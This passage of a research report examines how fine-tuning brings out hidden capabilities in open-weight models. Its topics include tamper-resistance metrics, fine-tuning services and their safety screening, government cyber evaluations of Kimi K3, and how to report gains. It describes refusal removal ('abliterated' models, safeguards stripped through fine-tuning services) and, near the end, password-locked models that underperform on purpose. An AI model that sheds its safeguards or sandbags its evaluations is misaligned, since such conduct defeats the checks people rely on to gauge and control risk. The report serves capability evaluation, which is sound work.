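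*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that researchers usually measure the resources an attack requires by the number of training steps. But one step can process far more text than another. Casper and colleagues list tokens, computing and human effort as alternatives, and a defence can look strong on one measure and weak on another. For example, a curve plotted against steps would make the *Deep Ignorance* attack look demanding, although its computing cost only about as much as a restaurant meal for two. Its data may have cost thousands of times more than the computing.

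Many studies report scores only before and after fine-tuning, which omits how they change during training. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, give the example of a model that stays safe for 400 steps before its safeguards collapse and another that fails at step 50. Both may end with the same score. In their experiments, scores also sometimes recovered temporarily, so the result can depend on when the evaluator stops.

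Dahlgren and Muhamed propose summarising the whole run in one number, the tamper-resistance integral (TRI). At each step t, they multiply safety by capability and then find the area under the resulting curve:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt

T is the total number of steps. Safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The published scores are all below 1, so they must be averages over the run (the area divided by T).

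If both models in the example have a capability of 0.6 throughout, and their safety falls from 0.75 to 0.3 when the safeguards collapse, the product of capability and safety falls from 0.45 to 0.18. Over 500 steps, the model whose safeguards collapse at step 400 averages (400 × 0.45 + 100 × 0.18) / 500 ≈ 0.40, and the one whose safeguards collapse at step 50 averages about 0.21. A test at step 500 would give 0.18 for both.

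Multiplying the two scores at each step also prevents a model from scoring well by being safe and capable at different times. Suppose a model is perfectly safe but useless for the first half of a run, then perfectly capable but unsafe for the second half. Its average safety and average capability would both be 0.5, and multiplying those averages would give 0.25, but the integral of the step-by-step products is zero. *TamperBench* (2026), another shared testing framework, also reports harmfulness and general ability after fine-tuning, but as separate measures.

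Dahlgren and Muhamed scored eleven models over 500 steps. TAR came last, with a TRI of 0.145 in the main results and 0.161 elsewhere in the paper, even though its average safety was 0.917. That safety score implies the model answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It was probably failing to give valid answers, and the measure counts any wrong answer as safe. The model's average capability of 0.144 supports this explanation.

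Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini had the highest TRI, 0.358, without any special defence against fine-tuning. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully produced training data may have helped, but a high TRI can also result from good general ability and modest knowledge of biology. TRI does not measure whether anything was suppressed, so it cannot replace the curves.

Small differences in TRI are also hard to interpret. Llama 3 with one defence scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316. That gap could come from the difference in model version, or from chance, since each benchmark used only 100 questions. TRI also covers only 500 steps, a twentieth of the budget in *Deep Ignorance*, so it would not detect a collapse at step 600.

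### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability, scoring 81% against 90.5% for the unfiltered version, according to company figures that Constantin reports. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, scored at chance on one of that paper's tests.

The filtering also took place at a different stage of training. Maier notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that K3.1 Pro differs from Kimi K3 mainly in its post-training, so Moonshot probably filtered only the data it added to an existing model. Anything K3 had learned about attacks in pretraining is then probably still in the weights, and the *Deep Ignorance* result would not apply, because it depends on a model never having seen the material.

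Nobody appears to have published a recovery test for K3.1 Pro as of early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the lost points would return after a little training or only after training on a large amount of specialist data.

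## Observations of fine-tuning services and released models

Most outsiders can't fine-tune models as large as Moonshot's Kimi models on their own computers, so they usually have to rent hardware or pay a company to run the training. Fine-tuning services let many more people bring out latent capabilities in open-weight models and some closed ones. But gains on a closed model are hard to measure properly, because the customer can't inspect the original weights or keep a copy of them.

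### What the customer controls

Customers of a closed service choose the data and a few settings. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, customers supply a file of demonstrations, ideally at least 100 to 500. They can also set the number of passes over the data, the adapter size, and a multiplier on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Google recommends leaving these settings unchanged for the first run.

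Google also sells reinforcement learning fine-tuning. According to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, customers can write their own reward function for two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The service trains an adapter and runs the tuned model on Google's servers. Each request to a tuned model costs 1.5 times the ordinary price, which matters to an evaluator who wants hundreds of attempts at every problem.

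Customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service choose a starting model, a training file and a method, as OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* explains. For training with rewards, they supply a grader that scores the model's answers. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed only o4-mini for this kind of training. Outsiders therefore could not use the service to find out what capabilities it would bring out in OpenAI's newer models.

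The choice is wider for open-weight models. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists 24 of them, including Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Tinker, a service from the American start-up Thinking Machines, supports models with 1 billion to more than 1 trillion weights. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers training with rewards, as described in its *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for open-weight models using OpenAI APIs*.

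These services have limits that could make a model look less capable than it is. Google accepts training examples of up to 8,192 tokens for most models and 2,048 for Llama 4 Scout. The successful tool trajectories that Pan and colleagues collected for software repair averaged about 19,000 tokens, so an evaluator would have to shorten or split most of them. Tinker trains only adapters. Thinking Machines believes that adapters match full fine-tuning in many important uses, especially when training uses rewards. But Donoway and colleagues found that adapters do worse than full fine-tuning when training has to supply a lot of information, so a weak result from Tinker would not rule out a larger gain from full fine-tuning.

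### What the provider screens

Providers also decide which trained models a customer may use. In 2025, Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* described two checks on the fine-tuning of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Before training, Microsoft scanned the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stopped the job if it found anything above a set level of severity. After training, it simulated conversations with the new model and blocked the model if harmful answers were too common. Customers could not change the thresholds.

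As of 2026, Microsoft still evaluates fine-tuned models and logs only whether the customer may deploy them. It also filters prompts and answers during use and monitors accounts for signs of abuse. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company checks all fine-tuned models.

Screening can distort a measurement because the evaluator can't score blocked models. If an evaluator trains ten versions of a model and the provider blocks three, the average score describes only the other seven, and the blocked three may have changed the most. This probably matters little in mathematics or ordinary programming, where little in the data would trigger the checks. In hazardous subjects, the provider may block exactly the runs that would show the worst case. Filters that operate during use have a similar effect, because the evaluator then measures the model and the filter together.

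The checks can also give different results over time. *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer's post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini passed the safety evaluation, but one trained later with the same data, random seed and settings failed it. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem from recurring. This is a single complaint, and hosted training may not be exactly repeatable even with a fixed seed, but the customer could not tell whether the model or the check had changed.

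Screening has not always worked. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that researchers have removed refusals from closed models through fine-tuning services. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, concluded in a January 2024 policy brief that closed models with a fine-tuning service are much closer in risk to open-weight models than people assumed. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting downloads therefore addresses only part of the problem. Toh and Jain add that a provider, unlike the publisher of downloadable weights, can still detect misuse and cut it off.

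### Why the starting point is hard to pin down

Downloaded weights make it straightforward to compare a trained model with its base checkpoint. The evaluator can keep the files and publish a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file does. Others can then confirm that they have the same checkpoint.

A customer of a closed service can identify a model only by its name. OpenAI's names often include a date, as in gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which distinguishes one release from the next. Google's sample code for tuning uses the name gemini-3.5-flash, which has no date. With either kind of name, the customer has to trust that the provider has not changed the weights, or the software that runs them, between the first test and the last.

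Training in several rounds can make it harder to tell which weights a run started from. Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* explains how to tune a model that a customer has already tuned. If the customer does not specify a version or a checkpoint, the service uses the default one. Two runs with identical instructions could therefore start from different weights if the default changed between them. Customers can avoid this by specifying both, but a published result that gives only the model's name would leave readers unsure where the training began.

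Closed models can also become unavailable. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. In May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service, and in July it excluded those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training runs from 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models stop working when OpenAI shuts down the models they were trained from, which will happen on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. After that, outsiders will not be able to repeat tests of these models or their fine-tuned versions unless OpenAI sells them dedicated capacity, as it sometimes does for retired models.

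Services for open-weight models avoid most of these difficulties. Google's service lets customers start from their own checkpoint if it has the same architecture as a supported model. It saves up to ten checkpoints during training in the customer's own storage, and the customer can take the finished model elsewhere. An evaluator can therefore see how the score changed during training as well as the final score.

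Some services don't let customers download a fine-tuned model, even when the starting model can be downloaded. Microsoft, for example, doesn't allow it for models fine-tuned for its serverless option, in which Microsoft manages the hardware. An evaluator who wants to keep both models for comparison needs a service that allows downloads, such as Tinker. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines published the full weights of its own model, Inkling, in July and offered it for fine-tuning on Tinker. In principle, an evaluator could download Inkling, fine-tune it on Tinker, download the result and test both versions on the same machine.

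### How other models raise the ceiling

Developers often train one model on the outputs of another. According to Axios, Thinking Machines did this in the last phase of Inkling's training, using data from open models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Google sells a service in which Z.ai's large model GLM-5.2 writes answers for smaller Qwen and Gemma models to imitate. Google Cloud recommends it when the larger model is much better at the task, and expects smaller gains when the two are close. This is consistent with evidence from software work, where imitation added 33 points to a Qwen model's score but did little for gpt-oss in computer security.

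The gain from fine-tuning depends partly on which other models exist. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model on a stronger model's safeguarded outputs and closed about 40% of the gap between the two on a chemistry measure. The effect was larger when the stronger model was more capable, so a ceiling measured today for an open-weight model may be too low next year, even though its weights have not changed.

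Suppose an open-weight model repairs 20 of 100 bugs, the best available teacher model repairs 60, and training closes 40% of the gap between them. The trained model then repairs 36. If a later teacher repairs 90 and training closes the same share of the gap, the same base checkpoint repairs 48 after training. An evaluator who reported 36 as the most that fine-tuning could achieve would have been right only for the teachers available that year.

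### What governments measured in Kimi K3

Government evaluators also test open-weight models, but not always after fine-tuning them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cybersecurity abilities (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in this area as of June, and with the best closed American models.

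One of the tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. Each of its 41 tasks involves a real flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model gets partial credit for progress towards a working attack, and TechInformed reports that the test distinguishes 16 levels of achievement. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any task, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

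The simulated attack had 32 steps and targeted a company network with about 20 computers. The evaluators estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3 and 28.5 for the strongest closed models. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten.

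Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best closed models in these tests, but there is little evidence of how far behind. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. Kimi K3 failed all 41 code execution tasks, but a model with a true success rate of 7% on similar tasks would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. The later steps in the network also take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so a model at step 17 is probably less than halfway to step 32 in terms of difficulty.

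UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary. They ran only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall computer security ability on ExploitBench alone. The estimates for other models use more tasks and cover more kinds of work, so Kimi K3's estimate has a wider interval. Its overall score would also be misleading if it is unusually good or bad at attacking browsers.

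The comparison also favours the closed models in one respect, because the evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, whereas the versions on sale have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. The gap between 17 and 28.5 steps therefore reflects underlying ability rather than what a member of the public could get from each model. For someone whom the safeguards would stop, the gap could be much smaller or even reversed.

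UK AISI and CAISI do not report any fine-tuning of Kimi K3. They published the first version of their assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights, so they probably tested a hosted copy. The assessment therefore covers the model as Moonshot supplied it, unlike OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, and its scores are a lower bound on what someone with the weights could achieve.

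It is unknown how much fine-tuning could raise those scores. Removing refusals would probably add little, but training that improved the model's skills could add more. Kimi K3.1 Pro's much higher score on Moonshot's in-house security test suggests this, although that test is different and few outsiders have Moonshot's resources.

The assessment's published score of 32% also can't serve directly as the baseline for such a study. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under a licence that allows modification, but a downloaded copy may differ slightly from a hosted one, as a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss differed from the release version. An evaluator would need to run the original tests on the downloaded weights before fine-tuning them, and compare the new score with that result instead of the published one.

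Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the model would fill at least 35 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training would need extra memory. The larger gpt-oss model fits on one such processor. Far fewer groups can therefore afford to fine-tune Kimi K3 themselves, though a service that handles models of this size would remove much of the difficulty.

The ranking also went out of date quickly. By October, Lambert (2026) considered GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to have crossed the capability threshold set by Claude Mythos (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). Anthropic had presented Mythos, a closed model, as a serious security concern in April. Lambert's view is a commentator's judgment and did not come from repeating the government tests. Still, Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 in July is weak evidence about the best open-weight models at the end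 of the year.

### Modified copies in circulation

People have already changed and republished many open-weight models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing such models, hosted more than 6,500 with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that somebody has removed their safeguards. Many were still available when the article appeared in November, although the site had taken down one that its maker advertised for cyberattacks. Gizmodo also describes a commercial product with its safeguards removed.

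Other counts differ because they use different criteria. In May, the American public radio station WYSU (2026) reported more than 6,000 models with the "abliterated" label alone, up from about 600 in 2024. The 6,500 figure includes more labels, so the difference between the two does not measure growth over two months. The tenfold rise since 2024 is better evidence of a trend because it is based on one label, but that label refers to a fairly new technique, so some of the increase may reflect people switching from older ones. The 2025 study *Uncensored AI in the Wild* examined 8,608 repositories, more than either later count.

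The labels are also an imperfect guide because the person who uploads a model usually chooses them. A count by label misses modified models without a label and includes labelled models whose safeguards still mostly work. It can also include near-copies. Toh and Jain note that a substantial share of the models on public sites are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a fairly small number of originals. If one person removes a model's refusals and five others upload compressed versions of the result, the count could include six models even though only one person removed any refusals.

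Even a perfect count would measure how many modified models are available, not how capable they are. Removing a small model's refusals generally won't enable it to repair a difficult program that it couldn't repair before, and may make it worse, as happened to Taylor and colleagues' test models on most tasks. A thousand modified copies of weak models could matter less than one copy of a strong model, and the total of 6,500 doesn't distinguish weak models from strong ones.

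*Uncensored AI in the Wild* also tested selected models on unsafe prompts. Such tests can show whether a modified model complies more often. To find out whether it is also more capable, researchers would have to give it and its base checkpoint the same capability tests, with enough harmless tasks that refusals did not lower the base checkpoint's score. They would also have to decide how to sample the models. A random sample of the 6,500 would represent the typical upload, while a sample weighted by downloads would better reflect what people use.

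Counts of uploads also miss models that companies sell directly. In September, Gizmodo reported that a start-up called Abliteration had launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards, about a month after Z.ai released the weights. The company advertises it for security testing that other models refuse to do. Including it would add only one model to a count, but it could have more users than thousands of obscure uploads. The company's description is evidence that the model will do this work, but not that it does it better than GLM-5.3.

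The counts are even less direct evidence of harm. To cause harm, someone has to find a modified model, be able to run it, want to do damage and succeed at the steps the model does not do for them. Most people who download one may want it for fiction, research or authorised security testing, and the counts do not record their purposes. The counts also lack an obvious baseline. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, so 6,500 would be about 0.3% of them. That share is no more informative about harm than the count itself, because a single capable model could be enough for a serious attack.

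Close observers disagree about how much damage open-weight models have done. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that models without safeguards were "certainly problematic". Lambert argued in early October that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. By the end of the month, after a wave of reports about serious software flaws, he largely stood by this but was less confident. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Settling the disagreement would require evidence from incidents about which model the attackers used, whether someone had modified it, and whether the attackers could have done the same with the original.

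## Expressing the gain over the base checkpoint

The gain from fine-tuning is the fine-tuned model's score minus a baseline score. Evaluators of an open-weight model can choose among several reasonable baselines, and the same fine-tuned model can show a large gain or almost none depending on which they choose.

### Choosing a baseline

Imagine a test of 100 repairs to the login code of ordinary websites. The released model treats them all as security work and refuses, so it scores 0. An evaluator trains it to stop refusing, lets it run code and make three attempts at each task, and then trains it on records of other repairs. It now solves 35 tasks. A stronger model, used as the reference, solves 60. The share of the gap that the evaluator has recovered is

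gap recovered = (fine-tuned score − baseline score) / (reference score − baseline score)

| Version of the model | Tasks solved | Gap recovered if this is the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0 | 58% |
| As released, with tools and three attempts | 0 | 58% |
| Refusals removed, no tools, one attempt | 18 | 40% |
| Refusals removed, with tools and three attempts | 30 | 17% |
| The same, after training on repairs | 35 | – |

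Measured from the released model, the evaluator has recovered 35/60 of the gap, or 58%. Measured from the model that complies and has the same tools, the evaluator has recovered 5/30, or 17%. Both figures are correct, but only the 17% measures what the training on repairs added.

Comparing the released model with and without tools and extra attempts isolates their effect, because the weights stay the same. The effect looks like zero here only because the model refuses either way. Once the model complies, they add 12 points. An evaluator who removed refusals after adding the tools would attribute 30 points to refusal removal, while one who removed refusals first would attribute 18. Testing all four combinations avoids this dependence on order.

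The difference between the refusing and complying versions mostly reflects willingness, but the training that removes refusals could also change the model's ability. The evaluator can check by giving both versions similar tasks that the released model never refused. The last five points are the effect of the training on repairs, which may have brought out an existing ability or taught a new one.

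The right baseline depends on the purpose. A baseline of zero shows how far the release score understates what users can get from the weights. Someone deciding whether to pay for specialist training should start from 30. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights needs the score of 35 itself, along with the scores of models that people can already use. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues reported the refusing, complying and specially trained versions side by side, but they did not fine-tune the rival models.

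Percentages from different studies may not be comparable either. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured the gap between pretrained-only and fully fine-tuned models. Recovering 50% of that gap is different from recovering 50% of the gap between a post-trained release and a stronger model.

### Testing the baseline fairly

A gain can also look too large because the researchers tested the starting model badly. Chandak and colleagues compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning with official or standardised scores for the same models. The starting scores in most of the papers were much lower. In several cases, even the trained model scored below the official or standardised score for the starting model. Better prompt formats, recommended sampling settings and longer answer limits can raise a score without any training.

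Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rerun the models, so a better set-up might have raised the trained models' scores too. Their analysis casts doubt on the size of the gains but does not show that they were zero. Running the base and trained models under the same conditions would show how large the gains are, which is one reason Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish trained checkpoints and individual answers.

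The starting model also needs enough attempts at each problem. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) counts a problem as a gain only if the trained model solves it and the starting model fails all of k attempts. For the paper's "effective gain", k is the number of attempts per problem during training. For its "absolute gain", k rises until one more attempt would improve pass@k by less than a small fraction, ε, of its current value.

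The absolute version is a weaker test than the word "absolute" implies. Each further attempt adds no more to pass@k than the average earlier one, so the relative improvement at attempt k cannot exceed 1/(k − 1). With ε set at 1%, the count stops by about the hundredth attempt. A base checkpoint that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would have a 90% chance of failing all 100, and the problem would wrongly count as a new ability.

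Token limits also affect scores. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models from Anthropic and OpenAI on seven benchmarks, with token budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they allowed 5 million tokens per attempt instead of the usual 64,000. Scores on that test, research-level mathematics and command-line tasks kept rising well beyond the usual budgets, while some other tests showed smaller gains. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test at one small budget can miss part of their progress.

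Letting models submit another answer also raised scores. On Humanity's Last Exam and a software test, it helped considerably more when the models were told whether their previous answer was right. A test of two models with the same token limit is therefore unequal if only one receives this feedback.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. For a fine-tuned model, this would show whether training enabled it to solve more tasks or mainly to finish within the budget, as Yang found at small budgets when comparing reasoning models.

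### Where the ratio misleads

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the ratio as "performance gap recovered" in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones, using the weak model's score as the baseline and the score of the same strong model trained on correct answers as the reference. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on answers from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, strong models usually recovered only about 10%.

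Their reference suits the ratio because it shows what the same model can do with better training. A stronger model or a human expert is a less stable reference. If a new reference model solved 90 of the login repairs instead of 60, the share of the gap recovered by training on repairs would fall from 17% to 8%, even though the fine-tuned model had not changed.

Another option is to use what developers have achieved with similar resources as the reference point. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates a high but attainable post-training score for models built with a given amount of compute. These scores rose with compute more consistently than the scores of pretrained-only models. This reference depends less on any single rival, but it still describes only what similar models have reached, so the model under test could exceed it.

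The ratio becomes unstable when the baseline and the reference are close. If the reference solved only 32 repairs, the five-point gain would be 250% of the gap. Even when the reference solves 60, small errors in the baseline change the ratio considerably. If the complying model's true score were 27 instead of 30, the gain would be 24% of the gap, and if it were 33, only 7%.

The ratio is meaningless when the reference scores below the baseline. If a model fell from 30 to 25 and the reference scored 20, the model would appear to have recovered 50% of the gap even though it got worse. Averaging the ratio over several tests can also mislead. Suppose a model gains 2 points of a 2-point gap on one test and 4 points of a 40-point gap on another. Its ratios are 100% and 10%, which average 55%, but it has gained only 6 of the 42 available points, or 14%.

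Readers can spot these problems only if the evaluator publishes the raw scores with the ratio. A model that rises from 0 to 10 against a reference of 60 also recovers 17% of the gap, but it is much less useful than one that solves 35 tasks.

### Chance, test data and effort

On 100 tasks, a rise from 30% to 35% could easily be luck. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +18 points. Comparing the models task by task narrows it. For example, if the fine-tuned model solved eight tasks that the base model failed, and failed three that the base model solved, the interval would be about −1 to +11, which still includes zero. With the same scores on 1,000 tasks, even treating them as independent would give an interval of about +1 to +9.

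Repeated evaluation runs help separate a gain from random variation. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* tested nine models 20 times each with different random seeds and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Scores varied most on small mathematics tests. Changing the hardware shifted one model's AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. The paper recommends averaging at least ten runs. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation in the answers, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from testing on only 30 problems. An evaluator also has to repeat the training to measure how much its results vary.

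Someone estimating the worst case has good reason to report the best of several training runs, but should choose that run without using the test scores. If five runs are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average, which is most of the five-point gain in the example.

Burns and colleagues measured how much such a choice can matter. When they used the correct test answers to decide when to stop training, the gap recovered on language tasks was 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training and 10 points higher than with a stopping rule that used only the weak model's answers. They treat the figure as a diagnostic rather than a valid result, because a real user would not have the correct answers.

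Keeping the test questions out of training may not be enough. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training questions gave almost the same score as training on its test questions. The evaluator therefore also needs a test from a different source, preferably one written after the base checkpoint's training data was collected, which reduces the risk that the model saw the questions in pretraining. The evaluator can search the fine-tuning data for copies of the test questions, but seldom has the pretraining data. Without it, the evaluator can check whether the base checkpoint completes test questions from their opening words, as Wu and colleagues did.

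How many people could reproduce a score depends on the effort behind it. A score of 35 suggests that many people could reach it if it took a weekend with public data, but few if it took a year with private data. The evaluator should state the compute used (including failed runs), the staff time, and the number and source of the training examples. The source matters because examples from a stronger model may teach new skills. These figures apply only to the exact checkpoint tested, which a checksum can identify.

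The evaluator should also measure general ability before and after training. A model that gained five login repairs but lost 20 points on ordinary programming would be worse for most users, despite its higher score on the main test.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Five points on one test may represent a larger improvement than five points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training computing to match an improvement made after training. To calculate it, they take a model trained with computing C, measure its score with and without the improvement, and estimate the computing C′ that an unimproved model would need to reach the higher score:

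compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

In one example, researchers changed how they trained a model to check mathematical solutions, which raised its accuracy by 8 percentage points. Without the change, a model trained with about 200 times as much compute had scored 20 points higher than this one. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about eight.

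Davidson and colleagues applied the method to published results for fine-tuning, prompting, tools and scaffolds. Most of the improvements were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than 20-fold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They concluded that developers should treat a measured dangerous capability as a lower bound, and suggested a safety buffer, with developers taking precautions before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous.

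However, the result depends heavily on how much extra computing helps on the chosen test. If ten times the computing adds 10 points, a five-point gain is worth about three times the computing, but if it adds only 1 point, the same gain is worth 100,000 times. Davidson and colleagues had this difficulty with Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on scientific and mathematical text. They estimated that fine-tuning was worth 1,700 times the computing on the MATH competition problems but only five times on GSM8K. They call some of these estimates implausibly high. The unit is also meaningless for a task that unimproved models cannot do at any size.

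In *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, Eli and Joel later tried to estimate how quickly such gains were growing, as part of risk-assessment work for the organisation SaferAI. They found too little data, and recommended testing models directly on benchmarks relevant to dangerous capabilities.

Other researchers applied the unit to pretraining methods, which they could test in controlled experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* did this with a small version of GPT-2. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the gain can change with scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an older design at one level of performance and 29 times at a better one. Multiplying the separate gains from one set of improvements also overstated their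 combined gain, giving 21.7 times when the measured gain was only 7.9.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports progress both as a decrease in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability and as an increase in the capability reached with a fixed amount of compute. The compute-equivalent gain is still useful for describing such broad trends. For a single open-weight model, though, converting a score into compute adds uncertain assumptions about scaling, and the original score already shows how many tasks the model can do.

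### What a failed attempt can establish

If training adds little to a model's score, an evaluator may want to conclude that the model has reached its limit. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives three conditions that would justify this conclusion. A model that underperforms on the test must also underperform on the training tasks, the training must penalise that underperformance, and the penalty must be enough to remove it. If all three hold, the score after training should be close to the best the model can do.

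The password-lock experiments of Greenblatt and colleagues support the last condition, because training on good demonstrations usually restored the hidden performance. But researchers can check recovery only up to a level they have already observed. If a model has an ability nobody has seen it use, they have no password score to compare with the trained model's score and could miss that training fell short.

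Each condition can also fail. Redwood Research gives the example of a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one of the test tasks, the training never addresses the problem. Training on human demonstrations may also penalise the wrong behaviour if the model can do better than the demonstrator or works best in a different way. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts, so training them to imitate people could make them worse.

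Even a good training signal may not bring out an ability, because there may be too few demonstrations, or because a failure that occurs on only a few tasks may barely affect the average loss. If training with rewards alone fails, that is particularly weak evidence of a limit, since good examples restored abilities that rewards had not brought out in Jang and colleagues' models.

For open-weight models, the result also depends on who made the attempt. A test team can set an upper bound on what attackers could do only if it has at least as much skill and labour as they do. Redwood Research suggests that 100 full-time contractors could plausibly outmatch the lone attackers they stand in for, but no team can anticipate everything that the research community will discover later. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have sometimes brought out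 latent capabilities long after a model's release. A developer can repeat the test as methods improve, but it can restrict the model in response only if it has kept the weights private, because it cannot recall published copies.

Failing to elicit an ability with a given effort does not show that the ability is absent. Reporting the failure requires only an accurate account of the attempt. If a fine-tuned model fails 300 independent attempts at a task, for example, its true success rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. That limit applies to the model with those weights, prompts and tools, and does not limit what different training could achieve.

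Claiming that a checkpoint lacks an ability requires much stronger evidence. The same method should succeed on a comparable model known to have the ability, to show that the method works. The score should also stay low with larger training budgets, good demonstrations from several sources, and reward-based training. A slow recovery curve would help, as would an independent reason to expect the ability to be missing, such as a record that the developer filtered the relevant documents out of pretraining. Even then, the claim would cover only the current checkpoint, since enough new training might still supply the ability.

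A fine-tuning method that fails on one checkpoint may still work on another. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 brought out substantial reasoning ability in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved little or got worse, so a team that tested only those might have wrongly dismissed the method for the whole family.

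Wallace and colleagues used limited data and simple tools, so OpenAI's security result for gpt-oss supports only the weaker claim that an attacker with similar methods would have gained little in August 2025. Similarly, the rise from 30 to 35 on the login repairs, with a margin of error that includes zero, supports the claim that this training added little, but not that the model can never solve more than 35.

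## What published guidance and law ask evaluators to report

A score after fine-tuning means little unless readers know how hard the evaluator tried. Five published texts set expectations about this. METR (2024) wrote example guidelines for bringing out a model's full abilities. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is draft voluntary guidance from the part of NIST now called CAISI. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises the institute's practice, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies only to OpenAI. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, but its safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models.

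| | Fine-tuning | Assumed attacker | Version to test | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | At least basic training | Anyone who can make moderate improvements | The highest-scoring one | Third parties can review the test records |
| U.S. AI Safety Institute | Recommended | Matched to the threat, with allowance for any gap | Several, during and after training | The public, except for dangerous detail |
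| AI Security Institute | Not among its published examples | Varies in skill, knowledge and computing | Not specified in the summary | Colleagues within the institute |
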